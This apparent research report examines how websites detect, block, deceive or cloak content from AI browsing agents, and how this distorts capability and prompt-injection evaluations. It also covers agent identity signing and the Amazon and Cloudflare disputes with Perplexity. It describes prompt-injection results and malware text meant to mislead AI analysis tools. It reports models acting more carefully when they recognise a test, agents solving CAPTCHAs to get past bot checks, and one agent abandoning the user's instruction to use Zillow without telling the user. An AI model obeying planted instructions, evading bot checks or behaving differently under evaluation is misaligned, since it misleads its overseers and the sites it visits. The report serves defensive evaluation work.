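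An attacker who warns an agent about decoys may also make it too cautious. In the same earlier test, warned agents were much less likely to cause the most damaging outcomes. OpenAI made a similar point at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, while discussing how its own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Tracebit's newsletter quotes the company as recommending honeytokens because "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker." Tracebit's finding seems to conflict with Horizon3's finding that recognizing a trap rarely stopped a model. One possible reason is that Tracebit's agents were told to act stealthily where possible, which gave them a reason to avoid anything that might raise an alarm.

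### The same methods in malicious hands

Methods for misleading hostile agents can also work on honest ones. A scam site could use planted text to stop an assistant from checking it, and a shop could keep price-comparison agents away from its products. Criminals used some of these methods before defenders did. According to Cox, the security company Check Point reported malware in 2025 containing text that told AI analysis tools the malware was harmless, and another company, Socket, found malicious software with text meant to make such tools refuse to examine it.

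Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that publishing weaknesses helps defenders more than attackers, because developers can fix only the weaknesses they know about. Before publishing, they told Meta, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute about rare character sequences that disrupted those developers' models, and they planned to delay releasing the examples by a month. Roh and colleagues withheld their attackers' working exploits. Tracebit put its context bombs online for anyone to use. Criminals already knew the basic trick, so the main risk is that a tested, ready-made collection saves them work.

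Training models to ignore instructions and doubtful claims in the material they read would make legitimate agents safer on hostile sites, but it would also make attacking agents harder to mislead. Defenses that only need an agent to touch a decoy should remain effective longer. A canary still raises an alert if the agent does not act on its contents, and a router can still send the agent to an isolated copy.

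Mantis's option of taking over the attacker's machine could also harm an innocent owner, because attackers often work through computers they have already broken into. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that hacking back raises legal and ethical problems, and they tested it only on isolated machines.

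## What selective behavior does to agent evaluations and red-teaming

Developers test browsing agents mainly to learn how many tasks an agent can complete and how well it resists hostile pages. Resistance tests often involve red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

Websites that treat agents differently can distort both capability evaluations and red-teaming. If a site blocks the agent during a capability test, evaluators may score this as the agent's failure and underestimate its capability. If a hostile site recognizes the testers and stays harmless, the agent looks safer than it is. Blocking can also make an agent look safer, because a hostile page that never loads can't divert it, and evaluators may count the visit as a successful defense.

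### Blocked pages in capability tests

Many evaluations use WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 published results on it, with success rates from 44% to 90.5%. Three of the evaluations counted CAPTCHAs and rate limits as the agent's failures. The paper lists how the other eight scored them as unknown, so some of the gap between agents' success rates may come from differences in scoring.

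*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced another live test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. The team left out sites whose bot protection would stop an agent. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks, and the team's breakdown of its errors has no separate category for blocked pages. Leaving out protected sites makes failures easier to interpret, but the score covers only sites that admitted agents when the team chose the tasks.

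*Back to Basics* (October 2026) reports blocks on both Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager. On nine Online-Mind2Web sites, including Target, Kaggle and Google Shopping, at least half of the attempts ended with the agent reporting a bot check or denied access. These sites accounted for 20 of the 300 tasks. They may have added checks since 2025 or rated the new testers' network as less trustworthy. On WebVoyager, nearly all the blocks came from Cambridge Dictionary, where 93% of 86 attempts ended at a Cloudflare check. Each of the other 14 sites blocked at most 2.4% of attempts.

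After the researchers removed the blocked sites, one agent's success rate rose only slightly on Online-Mind2Web, from 25.7% to 26.1%, but went from 60.3% to 69.2% on WebVoyager. Blocks account for at most about half of the WebVoyager increase, because the researchers also removed 64 impossible or outdated tasks from that benchmark. The agent had passed 388 of the original 643 tasks. Even if it had failed all 43 blocked dictionary tasks, removing only those would have raised its score to 388 ÷ 600, or 64.7%.

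The testing itself may have caused some of these blocks. The team noticed that bot checks became more common as it sent more requests from one address, so on Online-Mind2Web it waited two minutes between attempts on the same site. A person who sends an agent to a shop once would use much less of the site's request limit.

*WebFovea* (2026) lists its failures by cause. Of 100 tasks on live sites, 16 were on sites the researchers could not reach from their network, and 13 had a reference answer that was out of date or used a different definition. Unreachable sites are weak evidence of agent detection, because a site can also be down or closed to visitors from a whole region.

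Blocks probably matter more when agents have to buy or book something. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 153 such tasks on 144 live platforms and intercepted the final request so that no real order or application went through. It generally scored a task as failed if an outside obstacle kept the agent from completing it. The best of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 51 tasks (33.3%).

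Zhang's team examined 26 of Sonnet's 102 failures and found that eight involved an anti-bot system. At that rate, about 31 of the 102 failures would involve one, and excluding those tasks would raise Sonnet's success rate from 33% to about 42%. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and some failures had more than one cause. But people had completed every task in the same recording setup, so the tasks were possible for a human visitor.

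A "blocked" label can also hide a mistake by the agent, as one ClawBench case shows. The model GLM-5 had to apply for an apartment on Zillow, but the site required it to press and hold a button to prove it was human. After several failed attempts, the agent moved to another rental site, where it submitted nothing. Zillow's refusal made the task impossible, but the agent could have told the user about the problem instead of ignoring the instruction to use Zillow.

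### How to score a block

Suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks. Sites block it on 20 of them, and it completes 48 of the other 80. Its success rate is 48% if blocks count as failures and 60% if the evaluators leave out the blocked tasks. In general, if sites block a share b of the tasks and the agent completes a share s of the rest, then

success rate with blocks counted as failures = s × (1 − b)

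Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent needs the 48% success rate, which counts blocked tasks as failures. A developer comparing two models is more interested in the 60% rate, which leaves out blocked tasks, provided that both models faced the same blocks. But leaving them out can bias the result, because travel sites and online shops refuse agents more often than documentation sites do, so the remaining tasks will include fewer bookings and more lookups. An evaluation that publishes both rates and the number of blocks lets readers choose which rate to use.

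Counting blocks as failures also rewards agents for getting past bot checks. An agent that declines to solve a CAPTCHA, as Claude for Chrome did in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, scores lower under this rule than one that solves it. In one ClawBench task, Sonnet 4.6 spent part of its time writing a program to solve a CAPTCHA instead of working on the user's document.

Akkil and colleagues avoid this incentive by letting a person solve CAPTCHAs on sites that the task requires. Evaluators may also retry after an outage or a rate limit, but not after the agent's own mistake. This measures what the agent can do once it gets into a site, but the method requires human labor and can't help if the site blocks the agent completely. Operator scored 68.6% under these rules, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original WebVoyager. The drop doesn't measure the effect of blocks, because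 Akkil's team also replaced easy tasks and required agents to stay on the named site.

Altered pages are harder to score than a site's refusal to serve an agent. If a site leaves the cancellation terms out of an agent's copy, the agent may read the page correctly and still give the wrong answer. An evaluator who has only the agent's screenshots will probably blame the model. ClawBench's recordings of people doing the same tasks could help, since an evaluator can compare the pages the person and the agent received.

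### What self-hosted tests gain and lose

Evaluators can avoid blocks by running copies or imitations of websites on their own servers. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on five such sites. The evaluators know the right answers, can reset the sites after every run, and can let agents place orders or be attacked without affecting anyone. *TimeWarp* (2026) cites anti-bot measures as one reason to avoid the live web, along with changing content and results that other researchers can't reproduce. It predicts that anti-bot measures will become more restrictive.

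The main loss is variety, because fully imitating a modern website takes a lot of work. Akkil and colleagues note that imitations often lack complicated date pickers, pages that keep loading as the visitor scrolls, and content embedded from other sites. Self-hosted sites also generally admit every agent. At best, scores on these sites correspond to the 60% in the example above, so they can't show how often a user's agent would be turned away.

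Comparing scores from live and self-hosted tests does not show the effect of blocks, because the tasks differ too much. The main agent in *Back to Basics* completed 36% of the tasks in a self-hosted set based on WebArena. On live sites, it completed 34% of the remaining Online-Mind2Web tasks and 66% of the remaining WebVoyager tasks. The two live scores were 32 percentage points apart, while the Online-Mind2Web score was only 2 points below the self-hosted one.

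### What the main safety tests measure

Researchers usually test indirect prompt injection in environments they control. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) uses copies of websites. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses imitations of six sites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn. In *AgentDojo* (2024), agents work with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools instead of websites.

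| Test | Where the attack text is | What counts as success for the attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | In content on the copied sites, such as the description of a software fault | The text diverts the agent at any point, or the agent completes the attacker's whole goal | Partial success in up to 86% of cases, full success much less often |
| AgentDojo | At set points in emails, files and other data | The agent makes the change the attacker wanted, such as sending an email | Under 10% for DeepSeek-v4-Pro |
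| TRAP | In a fixed place on each site | The agent clicks a planted button or link | 25% on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1 |

These attacks don't depend on a site recognizing its visitor, because the researchers insert the text themselves. AgentDojo has no site that could check a visitor's IP address or browser. The tests therefore measure how an agent responds to an attack, but not whether a real site would have shown the agent that attack.

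All three also cover only some of what a cloaking site could do. They count only actions, such as a click or a sent email, so an agent that believed every word of SPLX's false biography would have passed. TRAP puts its text where ordinary users can write, such as posts and calendar entries, while the operator of a cloaking site can rewrite the whole page.

The WASP and TRAP results are also fairly old. Their low attack rates may mean that an agent is resistant or that it is not very capable. Evtimov and colleagues call the gap between WASP's two rates "security by incompetence," because agents often followed the attacker's text but failed to complete the attack. In TRAP, Llama 4 Maverick clicked the planted link or button in only 17% of runs, but it also completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks.

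Newer models resist WASP's fixed attacks so well that *ceLLMate* (2025) calls the attacks too weak to test defenses. Its evaluation instead used scripts that carried out the attacker's goals directly, as if the agent had already been hijacked.

The AgentDojo figure comes from *AutoDojo* (June 2026) and applies to a fixed attack with no defense in place. Adding a filter reduced that attack's success rate to zero, but an attack that adapted to the filter succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

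Evaluators also need to know how often an agent fails without an attack. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) reports repeating 60 of its cases without the attack, three times each for every combination of agent and model. One measure of failure was 16 to 27 percentage points higher with the attack, so the agents' baseline unreliability could not explain most of those failures.

### Results in system cards

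AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 says that some of the model's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection, including in a browser. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. According to the same article, OpenAI thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved.

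Attackers can be much more likely to succeed when they try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 card for an older model, Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

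Test results also depend on the attacker's skill. Anthropic has described testing its browser extension with an attacker program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. An attack success rate of zero against such a program is stronger evidence that an agent resists attacks than a rate of zero against a fixed list of attacks.

The Opus 4.6 card breaks down its attack success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. These rates help predict what happens once an attacker reaches the model, but they can't show how many hostile sites would recognize a deployed Claude product and attack only that product.

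### When hostile sites stay harmless toward testers

The risk is greater when testers send an agent to hostile websites that other people run. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 hostile pages attack a company's deployed agent and succeed 10% of the time, for 100 compromises. The company then sends a test version of the agent to the same pages. On 600 of them, the site recognizes the test and sends a harmless page. The other 400 attack, again succeeding 10% of the time, so the test records 40 compromises in 1,000 visits, or 4%.

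If c is the compromise rate when a page attacks and h is the share of hostile pages that stay harmless toward testers, then

recorded rate = c × (1 − h) = 10% × 0.4 = 4%

A company that knew h was 0.4 could correct the result by dividing 4% by 0.4. But it can't learn h from the test, because a page that hides its attack looks the same as a page that has none.

The calculation assumes that attacks from selective pages succeed no more often than attacks from the others. In practice, an operator who works to recognize testers may also write better attacks. If attacks succeed on 15% of the 600 selective pages and only 2.5% of the other 400, the deployed agent is still compromised 100 times, but the test now records only 10 compromises, or 1%. Dividing by 0.4 would give 2.5%, a quarter of the true rate of 10%.

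### What zero compromises in 300 visits can show

If an agent makes 300 visits to hostile pages without being compromised, the rule of thumb 3 ÷ n puts the highest plausible compromise rate at about 1%. That limit applies to visits where sites treat the agent as they did in the test. The limit for visits where the agent is actually attacked depends on how many of the 300 pages attacked during the test.

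| Visits in which the page attacked | Highest plausible compromise rate when attacked |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 0 | No limit |

The second row is the example in which 60% of hostile pages stay harmless. Testers can fill in the first column only if they save each page as the agent received it and check whether it contained an attack. Without that record, a result of zero could belong in any row.

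The visits also have to be reasonably independent. If the 300 visits were 20 visits to each of 15 pages, they might provide little more evidence than 15 visits, which would raise the limit to nearly 20%. The Opus 4.6 results suggest that repeated attempts are related. In about a fifth of the cases, the attacker still hadn't succeeded after 200 attempts, which would almost never happen if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. Some situations were therefore much safer for the model than others.

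The same rule applies to the Opus 5 result. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks and each counted as one trial, the highest plausible rate would be about 2.3%. But testers choose scenarios for a purpose, so the sample is presumably not random, and the true rate for attacks across the web could be higher or lower.

Three hundred visits to ordinary pages would show even less about how well an agent resists attacks. If one page in 1,000 attacked agents, the agent would have a 74% chance of encountering no attacks.

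### Tests that always show the attack

In WASP, AgentDojo and TRAP, the evaluators insert the attack themselves, so no outside operator can withhold it. The evaluators can reasonably argue that these tests already measure the worst case, because they present an attack every time, while deployed agents encounter hostile pages on only some of their visits.

This largely holds for how well an agent resists an attack it has read. GPT-5's 13% in TRAP does not depend on whether any real site can recognize GPT-5, and a developer can use the same test to compare two defenses without knowing anything about cloaking.

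A test has to make sure that the agent encounters the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that one of WASP's standard tasks asked the agent to add a set comment to a fault report, which it could do without reading the description that contained the attack. The paper changed the task so that the right comment depended on the description. TRAP also tested attacks in several positions on an imitation of LinkedIn, using three open-weight models and a task about a job candidate. The attack succeeded 52% of the time in the candidate's "About" section but only 4% of the time in a random post. The agents had much less reason to read the post closely, so the 4% is weak evidence that they can resist the attack.

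The attack also has to be strong. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) reported that attacks adapted to their targets compromised web agents more than 90% of the time on average. Pages that worked against one agent often worked against others. A fixed set of attacks can therefore be much weaker than the worst case, especially if a site can identify the visiting model and choose an attack to suit it.

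Models may also behave more carefully when they recognize a test. *WARP* examined 4,608 runs by six models on four safety benchmarks, including WASP and AgentDojo. When asked what each run was for, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. On the DoomArena benchmark, adding an explicit sign that the run was a test lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while adding unrelated text of the same length did not lower it. This effect comes from the model rather than the website, so it can make an agent look safer even if every page delivers an attack.

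Assuming the worst case does not help estimate how often attacks occur. Suppose an agent gives in to 2% of the attacks it reads. If one page in 1,000 attacks it, a million page visits will lead to about 20 compromises. If one page in 100,000 does, the expected number is 0.2. Self-hosted tests can measure the 2% success rate, but how often pages attack has to be measured on the live web, where sites can treat researchers and real agents differently.

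An audit of a real site is meant to establish what that site does, so the auditor can't insert the attack and has to wait for the site to show it. If no attack appears, the site may be harmless, or it may have recognized the auditor, much as malware recognizes a sandbox.

The software an auditor uses can affect the outcome even if they test the right model. Lugoloobi and colleagues identified models by behavior that depends on the harness, so a site that has learned to recognize a company's deployed agent might not recognize the same model in a research harness, and might send it the ordinary page. Testing the deployed product avoids that mismatch. Disguising the test agent is less dependable, because Fayolle's team found that agents advertised as stealthy did not necessarily get past more defenses and were sometimes easier to detect.

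## Hiding an agent's identity or proving it

A developer whose agent keeps being refused or served doctored pages can make it look like an ordinary browser, so that sites don't react to it, or have it prove who runs it, so that sites can trust the name it gives. Hiding mainly protects against sites that would deceive an agent, while proof mainly helps with sites that refuse agents they can't verify.

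### Reasons to blend in

Zychlinski proposes that agents vary the traits that sites use to recognize them, so that they blend in with human visitors. In the attack, the hostile server sends its harmless page to people, known security crawlers and any visitor it can't identify, so an agent only has to avoid being identified to get that page. Zychlinski tested the attack but not this defense.

Some sites also withhold information from bots without meaning to attack them. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) gives the example of prices, which some sites consider too commercially sensitive to show to bots. A shopper's agent that looked like a browser would get the same prices as the shopper. The evidence that sites withhold information in this way is anecdotal. Some people defend a site's right to choose what it tells each audience, while others worry about the lack of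 transparency, especially on powerful sites.

Auditors have a stronger case for disguise. For a paired fetch, they need the page that people get, and a site may not serve it to an auditor who announces the audit. Zychlinski also suggests that security services run crawlers that imitate different kinds of users, as one research crawler already does to expose phishing sites. Another suggestion is a decoy agent that raises an alarm if a site tries to get it to use or send data it shouldn't. An auditor needs to visit each site only a few times, whereas a popular agent under the same disguise could make up a noticeable share of a site's traffic without the owner knowing.

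### What site owners lose

*Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* (Needham and Craig, 2025) reports that bots made about 23% of the requests to the BBC's main website, although the BBC used its robots.txt file to ask bots to stay away. They received between 10 million and 100 million pages a day, and some sent requests fast enough to overwhelm the BBC's smaller servers. The BBC found the true scale of bot traffic hard to assess because it couldn't identify bots accurately.

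Disguise also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. A site owner who doesn't know which bot is overloading the site will usually block the bot's network address. Nottingham points out that this also blocks everyone else who uses that address, and that they have no way to learn why. The owner also can't check whether an agent's operator keeps its promises, such as obeying robots.txt. If sites became unable to tell agents from people, some would presumably make every visitor solve a CAPTCHA.

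Another objection is that a disguised agent deceives a site's owner about something the owner wants to know. This matters less if the agent opens a public page that its user could have opened anyway, and more if the site has already refused that particular agent, as happened in two disputes involving Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and the Comet browser.

### How well disguise worked in tests

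Fayolle and colleagues found that measures meant to make an agent harder to detect often made it easier to detect. This is likely because a disguise changes only some of an agent's connection and browser traits, which creates contradictions that are rare in ordinary browsers. Their classifier did confuse one agent advertised as stealthy, but only with another version of the same product, not with a person.

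Lugoloobi and colleagues tested disguises against a classifier that identifies an agent's model from its actions. Random delays between actions made the classifier much less accurate. But when the researchers retrained it on delayed visits, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on the agents' actions than on their timing. Making the agents' prompts more uniform also worked only until the researchers retrained the classifier. A site operator could retrain a classifier the same way by running the disguised agent on its own pages and recording the visits.

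Neither study shows that disguise is useless against real hostile sites, because an agent has to fool only the detector that a site actually uses, which may be crude. The commercial cloaking packages that Invernizzi's team analyzed in 2016 relied on simple checks because those were good enough. A disguise might therefore work for a while against careless operators, but it is least reliable against those who put the most effort into recognizing agents.

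### The Perplexity disputes

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising some of its bots to access sites that did not allow them. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, with instructions barring all bots. When it asked Perplexity about these sites, the answers contained details from their pages. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, further requests came from bots identified as an ordinary browser, using addresses that Perplexity had not published. It estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 million to 6 million requests a day and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

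Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken an outside browser service's traffic for Perplexity's own, and that it used the service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that opening a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web. If Perplexity is right about the outside service, Cloudflare's estimate of the volume is far too high, but that would not explain how details from the test sites got into Perplexity's answers. The argument about users is a reason to allow the visits, but it doesn't justify identifying the visitor as an ordinary browser.

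The second dispute concerns Comet's assistant, which can browse and buy on Amazon from inside a user's own account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of breaking a 2024 agreement to pause shopping by agents and of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

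Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and California laws against unauthorized access to computers. On March 9, 2026, a district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as its users'.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. It concluded that the user, with the assistant's help, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and Mozilla had filed a brief supporting Perplexity.

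Amazon then asked the full court to rehear the case, but on September 10 the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* notes that the court limited the ruling to the facts of the case and set no broader rules for AI agents. The ruling depended on who accesses Amazon's computers, so it leaves open whether an agent has to identify itself.

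### How an agent signs its requests

The main proposal for proving an agent's identity is Web Bot Auth, named after a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, describes how it works. The working group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026. It is still a work in progress, and this version expires on March 5, 2027.

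The draft is meant to fix weaknesses in the current methods. Anyone can copy a User-Agent string. Published network addresses are harder to fake, but many operators rent theirs from cloud companies and lose the reputation they have built up if they have to change addresses. An operator could also agree on a password with individual sites, but couldn't do so with every site on the web.

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of digital keys. The agent's operator creates signatures with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. A signed visit works as follows:

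1. The operator publishes its public key at a web address. This address serves as the agent's identity, so the operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation.
2. Before sending a request, the agent's software signs a short text that includes the name of the site, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and when it expires.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the public key.
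4. The site looks up the public key. If it has no stored copy, it fetches one from the address in the request.
5. The site checks the signature against the key. The result is verified, invalid or, if the site couldn't get the key, unverified.
6. The site decides how to treat the visitor. The draft sets no rules for this decision.

The operator signs the agent's requests, and either the site or a company that handles its incoming traffic, such as Cloudflare, checks the signatures. ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests in August 2025, when Willison logged its visit. Its User-Agent string was that of ordinary Chrome, which is compatible with the draft. Meunier and Major note that an agent may want to present itself as a common browser so that pages display correctly, while still letting sites know what it is.

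Signing requests is simplest for agents that run on their vendor's servers. An agent on a user's own computer would need either a private key stored there, which the user could copy, or a signature from the vendor's server for each request. Local agents may therefore be the last to sign, and they are also the hardest for sites to recognize because they look most like their users.

A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes that operators publish a machine-readable card with information that a signature doesn't contain. The card would state an agent's identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. Kirazci works at Amazon, so the company is helping to develop a way for agents to identify themselves while suing over an agent that would not do so.

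### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds the private key matching the public key at the given address. This makes impersonation much harder, because a stranger can use ChatGPT's name but can't sign with OpenAI's private key. Signatures protect the operator as well as the site, since Nottingham points out that sites may currently punish a bot for what impostors do under its name.

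An attacker can still misuse a signature. If the signature covers only the site's name, anyone who obtains a copy can use it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours and also cover the specific page. If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the public key from the address where it is published, but sites will accept signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their stored copies of the public key.

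A signature also doesn't show that the operator is honest or that the site has authorized the visit. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again under a new one. The draft is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognize them.

Signatures would settle only part of a dispute like Cloudflare's with Perplexity. If Perplexity signed its requests, nobody could mistake those for someone else's, but the company couldn't prove that it hadn't also sent unsigned ones. Meunier and Major stress that a site can't infer anything about a visitor from a missing signature, including whether it is a bot.

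### Whether proof restores access

Claude's genuine fetcher retrieved most of the pages that sites had refused to an imitation of it, which is the best evidence that proving an agent's identity restores access. Chen and colleagues conclude that verifiable identity is the foundation of a trustworthy web for agents. However, the sites could recognize the fetcher by its published address, so the test doesn't show how many check signatures.

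Proof of identity helps an agent when a site wants to admit it but suspects an impostor, but not when the site objects to the agent itself. Amazon wanted Comet's assistant to identify itself so that Amazon could block it, and a signature would have made the blocking more reliable.

Unknown agents may gain less than well-known ones from proving their identity. Nottingham reports a concern that sites could start to expect every bot to authenticate itself, which would make it harder to introduce new bots and strengthen the companies that already dominate. Someone at an IETF meeting also argued that authentication would favor well-resourced organizations. Signatures do have one advantage for small operators, because anyone can publish a key, while a dedicated block of network addresses is expensive. But a site that verifies an unfamiliar key still has to decide whether to trust its owner.

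A signature can get an agent into a site, but it doesn't show that the agent received the same page people get. The agent signs its request, but the draft doesn't require the site to sign the page it returns. Even a signed page would prove only that the site sent it, since the site could sign a different page for people. Meunier and Major list "Providing different content to bots" among the uses of their system.

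There is little evidence on whether sites cloak against signed agents by showing them different content. Chen and colleagues cite a developer who visited 300 sites with and without signatures and found a handful with separate Markdown versions and one piece of hidden text. Three hundred sites are too few to show that such cloaking is rare, especially since few sites may have checked signatures at the time.

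### Disclosure and tailored attacks

Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that requiring agents to disclose their identity would let attackers send those agents "custom-tailored malicious payloads." One reply is that sites can already recognize many agents, so disclosure would give an attacker little new information.

A signature could help an attacker more than this reply implies, because detectors mistake some people for agents. In the earlier example of a site where agents make 1,000 of 100,000 visits, a hostile operator using a detector would show the deceptive page to as many people as agents.

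Signed requests would most help the operators who are most careful not to get caught. Such an operator could make its detector stricter so that fewer people see the deceptive page. If the detector wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000 but recognized only 60% of agents, the page would reach 600 agents and about ten people. If all the agents signed their requests, the operator could show the page to all 1,000 agents and no people.

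A signature could also help an attacker choose an attack that suits the agent's model. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier could identify a model only if it had been trained on visits through the same harness. A signature doesn't name the model, but it may reveal the vendor's product and therefore the harness. The attacker could then use a classifier trained on that harness.

Another reply to the warning is that attacks aimed only at agents seem rare. Chen and colleagues found no text shown only to agents that tried to steal data or hijack a task, but their survey could have missed sites that target only verified fetchers. Operators would also have more reason to build such sites if most agents signed their requests.

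An agent can also identify itself to some sites and not others. Under the Web Bot Auth draft, agents can choose whether to sign their requests, and a site can ask for a signature when it receives an unsigned one. An agent could sign only for sites that its vendor trusts and visit the rest unsigned, though more of those sites would refuse it. Signing whenever a site asks would offer much less protection, since a hostile site can ask too. A law that required disclosure on every visit would rule out this choice.

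### Proving approval without giving a name

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a site learns that someone has approved an agent but not which agent it is. An organization called an anchor first checks whether the agent's operator meets its conditions, such as being a registered company. If so, the anchor issues the agent a digital endorsement. The agent then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove to the site that it holds an endorsement from that anchor. In return, the agent receives a credential for a limited number of visits.

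The table compares what a site could do under the two proposals.

| What the site wants to do | Signed identity | Anonymous credential |
|---|---|---|
| Limit one agent's requests | Yes | Yes |
| Block one agent it dislikes | Yes | No |
| Review one agent's past behavior | Yes | No |
| Send bots a different page from people | Yes | Possibly |
| Send one particular agent a different page | Yes | Not by the credential alone |

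The fourth row depends on whom the anchor approves. If it gives credentials only to bots, the credential reveals that the visitor is a bot, and a hostile site can still send all bots a deceptive page. If it also gives credentials to people, a site can't use them to tell bots from people.

This proposal addresses the part of DeepMind's warning that concerns attacks tailored to one agent, though a site can still try to identify the agent by its network address or fingerprint, as Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge. Site owners also lose some of the accountability they wanted from identification. An owner who noticed an approved agent misbehaving could limit its visits, but could not find out who ran it or keep a record of what it did. The draft is at an early stage and, by its own account, has had little security analysis.

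### Signatures and outside audits

Checks that stop criminals from impersonating ChatGPT also stop researchers from doing so. Chen and colleagues could copy a fetcher's name, but they point out that outside researchers cannot send requests from a vendor's addresses or with its signature. As more sites check signatures, tests with imitation agents will increasingly measure how sites treat impostors rather than the real agent.

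A vendor could give auditors a signing key, but if the key were used only for audits, a hostile site could recognize the auditors and send them a harmless page. Sharing the deployed agent's key would avoid this, but anyone who held it could impersonate the agent everywhere. Meunier and Major also advise against using one key for unrelated purposes. The vendor could more safely fetch pages itself at the auditors' request, using the same servers and key as its users' agents. The auditors could then compare those pages with copies they had collected through ordinary browsers.

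## Monitoring what deployed agents are served

An AI vendor can monitor websites to learn whether they send its agent the same pages they send people. Most of the published methods for doing this are researchers' proposals, whereas website owners can already buy tools to monitor visiting agents and learn whom they act for and whether they cause harm.

### What a site can see of the person behind an agent

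When an agent runs on its vendor's servers, the site sees the vendor's network address and browser, which thousands of users may share. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 5, 2026) lists 14 problems that such agents create for websites. It mainly covers what it calls personal AI agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, which control a browser or computer in the cloud on a person's instructions. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) gives examples such as a customer disputing a purchase that an agent made, someone abusing a password through an agent, or an agent reading an article without anyone seeing the ads.

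VPNs and other proxies have long hidden users in a similar way, and sites could block them and ask people to turn them off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents. Rijo notes that Cloudflare doesn't say how much traffic comes from agents now or when they will account for most of it.

Cloudflare's main tool for telling apart the users of a shared agent is the Hashed User ID. When someone logs in to a participating site, Cloudflare converts the username into a string that identifies the account. The string stays the same across visits but is specific to one site, so two sites can't match their customers by comparing strings. Lee says in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that the company does not log or store the username for this service. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the site's owner can see an account's network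 addresses, locations, devices and browsers, and can block that account. Other people who use the same agent keep their access. The feature is optional and in early access for large customers of Cloudflare's bot-management service.

The ID works only if the user has an account and logs in, so it doesn't help a publisher whose articles agents read without logging in, one of the problems on Cloudflare's list. It identifies an account, not a person, so a thief who logs in with a stolen password gets the owner's ID. Agents also make some of the usual signs of theft harder to interpret. Lee gives the example of an account used from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. A customer in London whose agent runs in an American data center could innocently produce a similar pattern.

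Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), published a day before the list of problems, added more detail about agents. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a machine-written summary of that announcement, describes a count of requests from each agent and login records that name the agent. Site owners can also see which agents have acted for a given account. An unfamiliar agent might mean that someone has stolen the account, or that the customer is trying a new product.

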